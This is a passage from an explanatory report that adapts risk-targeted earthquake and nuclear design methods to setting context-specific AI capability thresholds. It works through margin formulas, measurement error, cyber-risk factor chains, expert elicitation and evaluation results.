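> P₀ × exp(−km) × exp(ke)

The developer doesn't know e and has to average over its possible values. If the errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average is an integral whose exponent is ke − e²/(2σ²). Completing the square turns this exponent into k²σ²/2 − (e − kσ²)²/(2σ²). The second part is just another bell curve, which integrates to 1, so only exp(k²σ²/2) remains. This gives the average yearly risk:

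> P = P₀ × exp(−km + k²σ²/2)

Setting P equal to the target and solving for m gives the margin that the context requires:

> m = ln(P₀/P*)/k + kσ²/2

The first term is the margin a developer would need with perfect measurements. It shrinks as k grows, because each unit of distance removes more risk on a steeper curve. The second term is the extra margin for measurement error, and it grows with k.

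The second term exists because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. With a k of 4, an underestimate of half a unit makes the true risk 7.4 times as high as it seemed, and an overestimate of the same size makes it 1/7.4 as high. The average is 3.8 times the apparent risk. With a k of 1, the average for the same two errors is only 1.13 times the apparent risk.

Because one term falls with k and the other rises, there is a steepness at which the required margin is smallest. Setting the derivative of m with respect to k to zero gives:

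> k = √(2 ln(P₀/P*)) / σ

The two terms are equal at this steepness. In less steep contexts, most of the margin covers the distance to the target, and in steeper ones most of it covers measurement error.

Under the formula, two contexts with the same P₀, σ and m have equal risk if m equals the average of their two k values multiplied by σ². The steeper context is safer if the margin is larger than this and riskier if it is smaller. For the building codes, σ was 0.8, so the break-even margin on Hadjian's typical curves would be about 2.2. The codes' margin was only about 1.0, so it makes sense that the Bay Area site, which had the steeper curve, had the higher risk, even though a steep curve makes each unit of margin more effective.

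### Three AI contexts with the same margin

In an invented example, a developer has three uses for a model. Each carries a risk of 1 in 100 per year at the reference capability, which the developer wants to reduce to 1 in 10,000. The measurement error σ is 0.5 units for all three, and the risk curves differ only in steepness. Risk grows 2.7-fold per unit of capability for a public chatbot (k = 1), 7.4-fold for a company agent (k = 2) and 55-fold for a security research tool (k = 4).

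| Context | k | Margin with perfect measurement | Extra for measurement error | Required margin | Yearly risk with a margin of 2.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1 | 4.605 | 0.125 | 4.73 | 8.8 in 10,000 |
| Agent | 2 | 2.303 | 0.250 | 2.55 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Research tool | 4 | 1.151 | 0.500 | 1.65 | 0.027 in 10,000 |

A fixed margin of 2.55 units puts the agent's risk at the target, but it puts the chatbot's at almost nine times the target and the research tool's at about 1/36 of it. The chatbot's risk is more than 300 times the research tool's, even though every context has the same margin, measurement error and risk at the reference level.

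With the same margin in every context, the chatbot is riskier than the target allows, and the researchers lose 0.9 units of capability that they could have had while still meeting the target. The developer could make every context meet the target by applying the chatbot's margin of 4.73 to all three, but the researchers would then lose more than three units.

In this example, the use whose risk grows fastest needs the widest margin only when curves are very steep, which may surprise many people. The required margin falls until k reaches about 6.1, where it is 1.52 units, and then rises. With no margin, the order of the risks reverses. The chatbot's yearly risk is then 1.1% and the research tool's is 7.4%, because only the measurement error separates them.

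Worse measurement also raises the required margin by very different amounts in the three contexts. If σ doubles to 1 unit, the chatbot's margin rises by 8%, from 4.73 to 5.11, while the research tool's nearly doubles, from 1.65 to 3.15. A developer who can afford to improve only one set of tests would therefore gain the most permitted capability by improving the tests for the steepest context.

Steepness can differ between contexts because some harms take more steps than others. Anterola and colleagues model some cyberattacks as chains in which every phase has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a better model raises the chance of completing each step from 80% to 90%. For a harm that takes one step, the chance of success rises by an eighth. For a chain of ten steps, it rises from 11% to 35%, and for a chain of 32 steps, it becomes 43 times as high. Alternative routes have the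 opposite effect. An attacker who can get in through either a phishing email or a software flaw needs only one to work, so improvement in either matters less.

Restricting access usually changes the curve's height rather than its steepness. The release factor that Anterola and colleagues use moves the whole curve up or down on a logarithmic chart. The formula then gives the value of a restriction in units of capability. Cutting exposure to 1.5% of the public level, the figure from their cyber calculation, reduces P₀ by a factor of about 67 and the required margin by 4.2/k, which is 4.2 units for the chatbot but only about one for the research tool. The calculation fails if the restriction becomes less effective as models improve, for example because a more capable model helps its users get around identity checks.

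### Where the formula goes wrong

On logarithmic scales, real hazard curves become steeper as shaking gets stronger, so a straight line that touches the curve at one point lies above it everywhere else and overstates the risk. Hadjian compared the formula with full integration for one hazard curve. The formula's result was 13% too high at a σ of 0.4 and 27% too high at a σ of 0.2. When he took the slope from a slightly rarer range of shaking, both errors fell to about 3%.

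The errors are much larger in other cases. For Christchurch, New Zealand, Bradley and Dhakal found errors ranging from 16% to about sevenfold. The error grew as the curve bent more and as the building's strength became more uncertain. They doubt that engineers should use the formula for design, because a computer can easily do the integral. Vamvatsikos (2012), in *Accurate application and higher-order solutions of the SAC/FEMA probabilistic format*, views the formula more favorably. In his Los Angeles example, a straight line that touches the curve at the building's median strength gives a yearly failure rate of 0.0050, but the true rate is 0.0015. Taking the slope from weaker shaking, where most of the risk comes from, gives 0.0014.

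Engineers know which way the curve bends for earthquakes, so a careless fit errs on the side of safety, but the direction isn't known for AI. If risk stays low until a model can complete a whole attack and then rises sharply, a line fitted to the low part of the curve will understate the danger.

Some evidence from cyber tests supports this. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. None of the models they list from before April 2026 finished it in 10 or 15 attempts each, though Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April, GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both averaged 22 steps. A developer who measured capability by average steps would have rated these two models equal, even though one appeared to finish the attack three times as often. But ten attempts are too few to be sure of the gap. Anterola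 and colleagues calculate that 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

The same tests suggest that errors may not average zero. Performance kept improving as models received more computing effort, with no sign of leveling off. A tenfold increase in the limit on the text they could process and write improved performance by up to 59%. A test with a low limit therefore tends to understate what a determined user could get from the model. If a test is known to read half a unit too low, adding half a unit of margin in every context corrects for it. An unnoticed bias of that size multiplies the risk by 1.6 for the chatbot and 7.4 for the research tool.

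The formula also depends heavily on rare, large errors. For the research tool, half of the average risk comes from cases where the tests understate capability by more than one unit, or two standard deviations. A bell curve puts only 2.3% of errors in that range. If large underestimates are more common than that, the true risk could be much higher, and it would take many repeated measurements to find out. A separate choice is whether to target the average risk or a level that the risk will probably stay below.

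A more basic limitation is that the formula has no upper bound, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. With a k of 4, a σ of 1 and no margin, it gives a yearly failure probability of 30. The formula therefore overstates the margin needed for very steep curves. In the extreme case, where harm is impossible below the reference level and certain above it, the formula gives an infinite margin. A margin of 1.86 units would be enough in the invented example, because a bell curve with a σ of 0.5 has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a larger underestimate. Contexts with very steep curves do need a somewhat wider margin than the minimum of 1.52, but the required margin levels off as the curve gets steeper.

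The formula also fails to reproduce the Memphis result. Because Luco and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking, their m equals 1.28σ. With this value, the formula gives a collapse probability of at least about 0.9% in 50 years, however steep the hazard curve is, but their figure for Memphis was 0.7%. The discrepancy arises because the formula replaces the real hazard curve with a straight line. Luco and colleagues integrated over the actual curves, so the published design values aren't affected. The formula is best for showing which way a threshold should move and roughly how far. Anyone setting a real threshold should calculate the integral instead.

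### What carries over from earthquakes to AI

The risk integral follows from the rules of probability, so it isn't specific to earthquakes. Talaat and Coman call their version of the method "hazard-agnostic" and say that engineers could readily extend it to wind and other external hazards. The same reasoning should apply to AI. When a system's true position on a risk curve is uncertain, one point on the curve doesn't determine its risk, so a developer needs to know how risk changes on both sides of the threshold.

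The inputs are much harder to obtain for AI than for earthquakes. Engineers measure shaking in the same physical unit in every city, but capability has no natural unit. The size of the unit doesn't affect the calculated risk, because the formula uses only the products km and kσ. Doubling every score on a test halves k and doubles m and σ, so both products stay the same. The greater difficulty is that the same models may rank differently on two tests, and no change of units can make the rankings agree.

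Estimates of σ are scarce as well. For the new maps, according to the federal program, researchers used thousands of computer simulations of collapsing buildings to estimate the chance of collapse at each level of shaking. Most AI safety tests provide nothing comparable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it surveyed relied mainly or only on the share of cases that a system passed or failed. Benchmarks typically reported that share without a confidence interval. A developer can't calculate the second term of the margin from a pass rate alone.

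AI contexts also share measurement errors in a way that buildings mostly don't. Poor workmanship in a Memphis office building doesn't weaken one in San Francisco. But if a developer offers the same model as a chatbot, an agent and a research tool, and its tests understate the model's ability by one unit, the risk rises 2.7-fold for the chatbot, 7.4-fold for the agent and 55-fold for the research tool. Each context can meet its risk target on average while the developer still faces a small chance that risk will be far above target in all three at once.

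The most important difference from earthquake engineering is that attackers adapt. A stronger building doesn't provoke a stronger earthquake, so an engineer can treat the hazard curve as fixed while choosing the design. A criminal who finds the public chatbot well protected may try to steal a log-in for the research tool instead. If attempts on the tool rise tenfold, so does its P₀, and its margin has to grow by 0.58 units to keep the risk the same. The developer's choice of thresholds can therefore change the curves it used to calculate them.

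Government experience with terrorism shows that risk is harder to estimate when it comes from an intelligent adversary. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the department's methods adequate for natural disasters but not yet for any other danger, because nobody had tested whether its other methods were valid and reliable. It noted that analysts of natural hazards could draw on historical records and physical models. Brandt, of Sandia National Laboratories, lists the behavior of an intelligent adversary among the problems with early risk assessments for the department. These judgments concern terrorism, and the Council's is from 2010, but the misuse of AI also involves an intelligent adversary. Accidents that no attacker causes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, are closer to natural disasters.

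An AI risk curve can go out of date even if the original estimate was correct, because defenses change too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) anticipates that developers will have to revise capability thresholds repeatedly as the surrounding infrastructure adapts to more capable AI. Seismologists also revise their maps, as they did with new data in 2008, but mostly because they have learned more about the same faults.

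## How can the risk curve of an AI system in a given context be estimated?

For most uses of AI, nobody can measure the yearly risk of a serious failure directly, because such failures are rare or have not happened yet. Researchers instead break the risk into factors, estimate each one and multiply them. They estimate some factors from crime statistics or user counts, but they still rely mainly on expert opinion for the chance that a model with a given test score will contribute to real harm, and the experts disagree widely. Automated driving is an exception because crashes are frequent enough to count.

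### A chain of four links

A simple chain for one deployment context is:

> Serious failures per year = N × p × q × h

- N is the number of attempts per year, which may be attacks or ordinary tasks that could go wrong.
- p is the chance that an attempt leads to a failure when nothing restrains the system. This link depends most directly on capability.
- q is the chance that the safeguards don't stop the failure.
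- h is the share of failures that do enough harm to count as serious.

If failures are independent and average λ per year, the probability of at least one failure in a year is 1 − exp(−λ). When λ is small, this probability is approximately λ, so an average of 0.001 failures a year means a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds chains like this for nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, led the work. One chain covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand payment.

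The model starts from a world in which AI gives the gangs no useful help. It assumes 10 such gangs (plausibly 1 to 40), each making 200 attempts a year (75 to 500). About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. Multiplying these gives about $102 million in damage a year.

The figure of 10 gangs comes from a smaller chain of estimates. The researchers started with about 700 affiliates, groups that rent ransomware from its makers, and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size. They kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, then the 40% of that group that both copy and encrypt data, then the 29% of the remaining gangs that get in through a software flaw. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible. Many of these percentages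 are rough, but readers who doubt the total can identify the one they disagree with.

The same numbers imply 128 successful attacks a year, so the probability of at least one is practically 100% even without AI. A risk curve therefore needs a rarer kind of failure, such as an attack that costs more than $1 billion. If, hypothetically, one in a million successful attacks did that much damage, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 7,800. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to such extremes, because people struggle to judge the likelihood of rare, enormous losses. They recommend modelling those losses separately.

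Other researchers use shorter chains. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They sort the result into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Broad bands suit the poor evidence and can reveal large differences in risk between contexts, but they can't establish that the risks are equal.

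### Which links change the level, and which the steepness?

Because the links multiply, their logarithms add, so the steepness of the whole curve, k, is the sum of the steepnesses of its links. A link that stays constant as models improve raises or lowers the curve without changing its steepness, while a link that grows with capability also makes the curve steeper.

| Change in the context | Link affected | Likely effect on the curve |
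|---|---|---|
| Only vetted users get access | Attempts (N) | Lower level, with the same steepness if better models don't attract more attackers |
| The model can run code and use a network | Chance of failure (p) | Higher level, and steeper if better models gain more from the tools |
| A classifier screens requests | Safeguard failure (q) | Lower level, but steeper if better models help users get past it |
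| An agent can't pay more than $1,000 at a time | Serious share (h) | Lower level, and flatter if owners would otherwise trust better agents with larger sums |

Even the number of attempts may depend on capability. In most of the nine cyber models, better AI either lets existing criminals launch more attacks or draws in new criminals. A developer that assumes a fixed number of attackers would underestimate both the risk and the steepness of the risk curve.

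The nine models don't account for limits on access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, which matter a great deal for comparing contexts. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access, which amounts to setting q at 1, because they reasoned that determined people could still get around the safeguards on leading AI models. This may be a sensible assumption for the world's total cyber risk, but a public chatbot and a restricted research tool differ mainly in who can reach those abilities. A developer would have to estimate q for each context and include it in the models as one more factor.

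Multiplication also gives the wrong answer if the links depend on each other and the estimates ignore that dependence. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in 100 does. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

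Engineers in older industries use diagrams to trace how accidents can happen. A *fault tree* starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an *event tree* starts from one fault and follows its possible consequences. The cyber models use a related diagram called a Bayesian network. For each stage of an attack, such as breaking in or taking over an administrator's account, experts estimate the chance of success given that the attacker completed the previous stage. The attack succeeds only if every stage does. This method accounts for some of the dependence between stages, but it leaves out partial success within a stage, and real attackers often get part of what they want.

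### How experts turn test scores into probabilities

A benchmark score is an input to this kind of model. Researchers estimate p from the score using *expert elicitation*, a structured way to collect experts' judgments when there is too little data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried it on a single link. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware after tricking an employee of a large company into giving it access. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts had to assume that the group had an AI model and that a particular task was the hardest the model could solve.

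The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles that had taken these teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. In a two-hour online workshop, experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle, writing down an estimate, discussing it in one of two groups, and then revising it.

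Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, and seven answered all the questions. The researchers excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The averages below come from the revised estimates in the study's appendix, which has figures from only five people for the three hardest puzzles.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's average | Group B's average |
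|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The groups' starting estimates were almost the same. Group A then estimated that a model able to solve the hardest puzzle would multiply the risk by 2.9 if nothing else in the chain changed, while Group B estimated 1.5, even though both had the same information about the model. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so such a model would help them greatly. Group B thought that puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

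Group A's average also fell slightly between the second and third puzzles. One expert called the third more tedious than creative, so the time people took to solve it overstated its difficulty. If a risk curve uses human solving time as its difficulty scale, errors like this can bend the curve.

The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models available at the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve everything in the benchmark. The pilot was too small to establish these probabilities, and participants noticed an upward bias from seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty. The pilot is more useful as evidence about the method, because it traced the experts' disagreement to a specific question that further research could address.

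The later cyber study applied the method to the whole ransomware chain. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of the ten links at each of five capability levels. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then met to discuss their reasons and gave a second round of answers.

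Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for a link was only a third of the value supplied for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues turned each expert's estimates into probability distributions. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each link from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a range of possible totals. Using only one expert's values in each round matters because someone who expects more gangs may also expect each attack to do more damage.

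This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers used people for only one of the nine models. For the others, they gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst and network defender, and treated its answers as five experts' opinions. They tested this shortcut on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. When the links were multiplied together, the human estimates produced much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger.

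The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did, but their estimates still covered a very wide range. With the best AI available in October 2025, the most likely damage from these ransomware gangs was about $103 million a year, but the 5th and 95th percentiles were $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a difference of about 200 times. With the human experts' estimates, the average total was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a few very high draws pulled it up. A threshold based on average risk would depend heavily on those few draws.

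Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help compare and rank risks. This is reasonable given how uncertain the evidence is.

### Does risk rise faster in some fields than in others?

The cyber models suggest that the risk curve varies with context, even within one field. As AI improves, the modelled number of successful ransomware attacks rises sharply for small companies but only modestly for large ones. The attackers and the method are the same, so an AI system's risk curve seems to depend on whom its users can reach. In the models of infrastructure sabotage, successful attacks also increase more against small facilities, although the number of groups attempting to attack large ones rises faster.

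Some of the modelled curves bend upward, which a straight line fitted to earlier AI systems would miss. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought AI systems from October 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins. They expected that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks would remove this bottleneck.

Fraud through fake business emails had the largest early increase in estimated risk because AI could already write persuasive, personal messages. The estimated risk fell for spying by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that poor AI advice would slow skilled attackers down, so they slightly lowered their estimates for several links, and these small decreases multiplied into a large one. They also often gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates, which lowered the average further, so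 part of the fall is a side effect of the method. All of these comparisons depend partly or wholly on simulated experts. They make a single steepness for every context look implausible, but they don't establish the right values.

Direct tests of AI also give very different results in different fields. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a long attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 in May. The May result matches the figure that Anterola and colleagues list for the model.

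In a randomized biology trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices tried to carry out laboratory work. About four of those with access to AI completed it (5.2%), compared with about five of those without (6.6%). The researchers found no significant benefit from AI, but there were too few successes to rule out a large one.

The two results don't show that risk rises steeply with capability in cyberattacks and hardly at all in biology, because the biology trial used models from mid-2025 and the cyber test used models from the spring of 2026. The studies also measured different things. In the cyber test, the model acted alone inside a computer, whereas in the biology trial, people had to understand the model's advice and do physical work with it. Models might improve a great deal before this extra step stopped limiting risk, or the limit might weaken gradually as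 they improve.

Neither result measures real-world harm. No company lost money in the simulated attack, and completing laboratory tasks falls far short of causing an epidemic. Getting from these results to harm requires estimates like those by Righetti and by Halstead, which Murray and colleagues describe. One is an estimate of how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The trial could measure the change in that share, but estimating the change in epidemic risk still requires judgments about how many people would want to start an epidemic and what would stop them.

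### Driving: a field where the harm can be counted

Automated driving requires much less of this guesswork because companies know how many miles their cars drive, and ordinary crashes happen often enough to estimate a rate. The usual benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers.

The benchmark has to match the context, however. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs (all figures here are invented). If they do 20% of their driving downtown, they average 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown and has 3 crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than that average. But human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 5.2, so the robotaxis are considerably safer than the people they replace.

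Chen and colleagues make this kind of adjustment for place and time of day in their *dynamic benchmarks*. They find the human crash rate for each area and hour, then weight these rates by how much the automated cars drive in each. The weights change as the fleet moves into new districts or starts driving at night.

Developers of other kinds of AI could use this method if they recorded exposure as carefully. For example, a company could count an agent's mistakes per 10,000 payments separately for known and unknown senders, instead of publishing one average for all its customers. If most of its test customers accept mail only from known suppliers, the overall average will understate the risk for a business that accepts mail from anyone.

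These benchmarks mainly measure the level of the curve, or how risky a place is for a given driver. To measure its steepness, a company would also have to compare successive versions of its software on the same streets at the same hours. Better driving software should reduce crashes, so this curve would slope downward as capability rises, and the limit would be a minimum capability rather than a maximum. Even for driving, the most severe crashes are too rare to measure quickly. Road users also don't usually search for a maneuver that would make a robotaxi crash, as a criminal would search for a way to deceive an agent.

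### From a laboratory score to harm

Inferring real-world harm from test results is the weakest step in estimating a risk curve. In the malware pilot, the two groups agreed on what the model could do but still produced very different curves. Murray and colleagues call this problem the "inference gap" and argue that building more hacking puzzles won't close it. Better measurements of the same kind would measure a model's capability more precisely without showing how dangerous that level of capability is.

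The gap may also differ between contexts. Ziosi and colleagues note that an advanced model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the other systems connected to it. A score from testing a model as a bare chatbot may be a poor guide to what the same model can do as an agent with access to a company's network. A developer could reduce this problem by testing the model in each context with the tools its users will have, but would still have to estimate the consequences of those abilities.

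Trials that compare people with and without AI are more direct, because they measure its effect on people's success. But they are expensive, they can test only models that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers attacking real targets. Murray and colleagues describe another approach by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on records of more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. They looked for the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI cuts the cost of each. Cost is easier to test than the chance of success, but someone then has to judge how many more attacks would follow if attacks became cheaper.

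Model builders could eventually use data on real losses to correct their estimates. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders know that something is wrong, but they may not know which part of the model is at fault, since the cyber models leave out improvements that defenders make in response.

The records are also poor. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and many keep quiet to protect their reputations. Estimates of the average ransom differ about fourfold between sources. Losses change quickly too. In one survey, the recovery cost for the smallest companies rose from $160,000 to $1.2 million in a year.

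These errors distort comparisons between contexts less than they distort estimates of the absolute level of risk. Suppose a developer overestimates the harm from every successful attack by a factor of five. If it sets thresholds so that the estimated risks of two contexts are equal, the true risks will also be equal, but each will be a fifth of the estimate. An error that affects only one context, however, will make the true risks unequal. For example, if benchmark scores predict success against small companies better than against large ones, thresholds that equalize the estimated risks will leave the two groups with different true risks.

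## How is a threshold worked out for each context?

A developer could set thresholds for different contexts in four ways. It could find the highest capability on each context's risk curve that meets the risk target. It could start from a reference level and adjust it by a factor for each context. It could sort contexts into a few classes and give each class one margin. Or it could allow the same capability everywhere and vary the safeguards. Earthquake engineers use versions of all four, so there is some evidence about where each goes wrong.

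In the invented example of a chatbot, a company agent and a security research tool, each context has a yearly risk of 1 in 100 at the reference capability and a target of 1 in 10,000. Under the margin formula, their limits are 4.73, 2.55 and 1.65 units below the reference capability.

### Searching along the risk curve

*Direct inversion* needs a risk target, a risk curve for the context, and an estimate of how far off the capability tests may be. It produces a capability limit in four steps:

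1. Choose the target, P*.
2. Guess a limit.
3. Calculate the average risk of a system that scores exactly at the limit, allowing for the chance that its true capability is higher or lower.
4. Lower the limit if the risk is above P* and raise it if there is room to spare. Repeat the calculation until the limit is the highest one that meets the target.

This works for a curve of any shape, including those for which the margin formula fails. For example, an agent's risk might rise slowly at first and then sharply.

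| True capability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| 60 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 70 | 10 in 10,000 |

The tests are right half the time, 10 points too low a quarter of the time, and 10 points too high a quarter of the time. With a target of 1 in 10,000, a first guess of 60 is too high, because a system that scores 60 may really be at 70, and the average risk over the three possibilities is 2.8 in 10,000. A limit of 50 is stricter than necessary, with an average risk of 0.19 in 10,000. If risk grows by a constant percentage per point between the listed values, the search ends at 56, where the average risk is 0.9 in 10,000. A developer that ignored measurement error would have set the limit at 62.

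American building codes use the same kind of search to meet their 1% collapse target. *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7* (Luco, 2011) gives the rule, which assumes a spread in building strength of 0.6 instead of the 0.8 in the original 2007 proposal.

The curve is the weak point of this method, because the search always ends in a precise number even if the curve is wrong. The building maps combine every site's hazard curve with one generic fragility curve, and *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that this may leave buildings less safe than intended where the local geology produces very different earthquakes. *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, raises the related concern that, if computer predictions of collapse are valid,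 modern buildings are not reaching the intended level of safety at every site. An AI developer would risk a similar error if it measured how well its safeguards resist its own staff and used that figure for the general public.

The building codes also contain an exception to the target. According to *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States*, the maps near known active faults used the shaking expected from a typical large earthquake on the fault wherever that was lower than the probabilistic value. In places, this cut the mapped shaking to 0.4 times the uniform-hazard value. Talaat and Coman write that the 2022 standard still uses the lower of the two values. Some of the most dangerous sites therefore don't have to meet the 1% target. An AI policy with a similar exception should at least list the contexts it covers.

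Spillatura and colleagues note that adjusting the level of shaking engineers design for is practical, but leaves the rest of the design process unchanged. They consider it more thorough to apply the risk target to the building's predicted response. For AI, this would mean checking the estimated failure rate of the finished deployment, with its actual tools and safeguards, as well as setting a limit beforehand.

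### Correcting a reference level with a context factor

Nuclear engineers avoid the search by using a formula. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *RG 1.208* sets out the version from ASCE 43-05, the 2005 standard that inspired the risk-targeted building maps:

1. Find the shaking that has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at the site.
2. Find the shaking that is ten times rarer, and divide it by the first value. The result is the slope ratio, AR. A low ratio means a steep hazard curve.
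3. Multiply the first value by a *design factor*, which is 0.6 × AR^0.8 or 1, whichever is larger.

The target is a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a part of the plant begins to deform permanently. Suppose two sites both have a 1-in-10,000 shaking of 0.20g, but the rarer shaking is 0.40g at one and 0.60g at the other. The rarer shaking is 2 times as strong at the first site and 3 times as strong at the second, and these slope ratios give design factors of 1.04 and 1.44. The engineers therefore design for 0.21g and 0.29g. If the ratio is above 4.2, the hazard curve is too far from a straight line on logarithmic scales, and under the guide engineers may use 45% of the rarer shaking instead.

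In *Risk (Performance-Goal) Based Approach for Establishing the SSE Design Response Spectrum*, Kennedy tested a similar factor on typical hazard curves from the eastern United States and California. He aimed for a 5-in-a-million yearly chance of core damage. For slow shaking of one cycle per second, the eastern curve had a slope ratio of 3.00, which gave a design factor of 1.01, and the Californian curve had a slope ratio of 1.79, which gave a design factor of 0.64. He then calculated the risk from the full curves.

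| Assumed spread in strength | Eastern site, yearly risk | Californian site, yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.81 in a million | 4.92 in a million |
| 0.35 | 3.98 in a million | 3.92 in a million |
| 0.45 | 2.81 in a million | 2.81 in a million |

The factor made the two risks almost equal under every assumption, but their common level fell by more than 40% as the assumed spread grew, so it appears easier to equalize risk than to get its level right.

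Results from a larger set of sites are less uniform. *Opportunities for Advancing Technology-Neutral and Performance-Based Design Methods for the Seismic Design* (Budnitz, 2010) reports calculations for 28 nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. With the 2005 method, the yearly risk ranged from 0.54 to 1.07 in 100,000, a twofold range, against a target of 1 in 100,000. A fixed factor can produce a wider range. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had used a fixed factor that was meant to make failure ten times rarer than the design earthquake. DOE (2002) found that failure was actually about 8 to 17 times rarer for slope ratios from 2 to 3, and that the resulting risks varied about sixfold for ratios from 2 to 6. The context factor therefore seems most useful for unusual sites. It requires a rigorous hazard curve for each site.

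### The choice of starting point

The 2019 edition of the nuclear standard, ASCE 43-19, multiplies the rarer shaking by a *scale factor* below 1. *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* (Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor, 2019) shows that the scale factor is the design factor divided by AR.

| Slope ratio | Design factor (from the 1-in-10,000 shaking) | Scale factor (from the 1-in-100,000 shaking) |
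|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 0.45 |

The two methods lead to the same design, but the scale factor hardly varies. *Generating Seismic Design Basis Spectra for US Nuclear Energy Facilities* (2024) calculated it for eight American sites, two types of ground and three classes of equipment, and recommends using 0.5 for all of them. Most of the difference between sites is already in the starting point, because engineers have to estimate the strength of the 1-in-100,000 shaking at each site.

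The same choice exists for AI. On the capability scale used here, multiplying the risk corresponds to moving a certain distance, so the context factor becomes a margin. If D is the number of units over which risk falls tenfold, and the measurement error is 0.5 units, the margin for a hundredfold reduction is:

> m = 2D + 0.29/D

D is about 2.30 for the chatbot, 1.15 for the agent and 0.58 for the research tool, which gives the earlier margins of 4.73, 2.55 and 1.65. A developer could publish the formula as a short table and look up each context.

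Alternatively, the developer could start from the capability at which each context's curve reaches 1 in 10,000. A single further margin of 0.5 units would then be enough for all three contexts. The yearly risks would be 0.69 in 10,000 for the chatbot, 0.61 for the agent and 1.0 for the research tool. When all three started from the 1-in-100 level, a common margin left a 300-fold gap between the risks. But the developer would have to know where each curve passes 1 in 10,000, and there is much less evidence about such rare failures.

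Talaat and Coman start from the failure target and calculate how rare the design earthquake has to be at each site. Their procedure has eight steps, which come down to five:

1. Set the yearly failure target for a part of the plant.
2. Read the slope ratio from the site's hazard curve.
3. Look up the chance of failure at the design earthquake that the design standard aims for. In the nuclear standard it is 1%.
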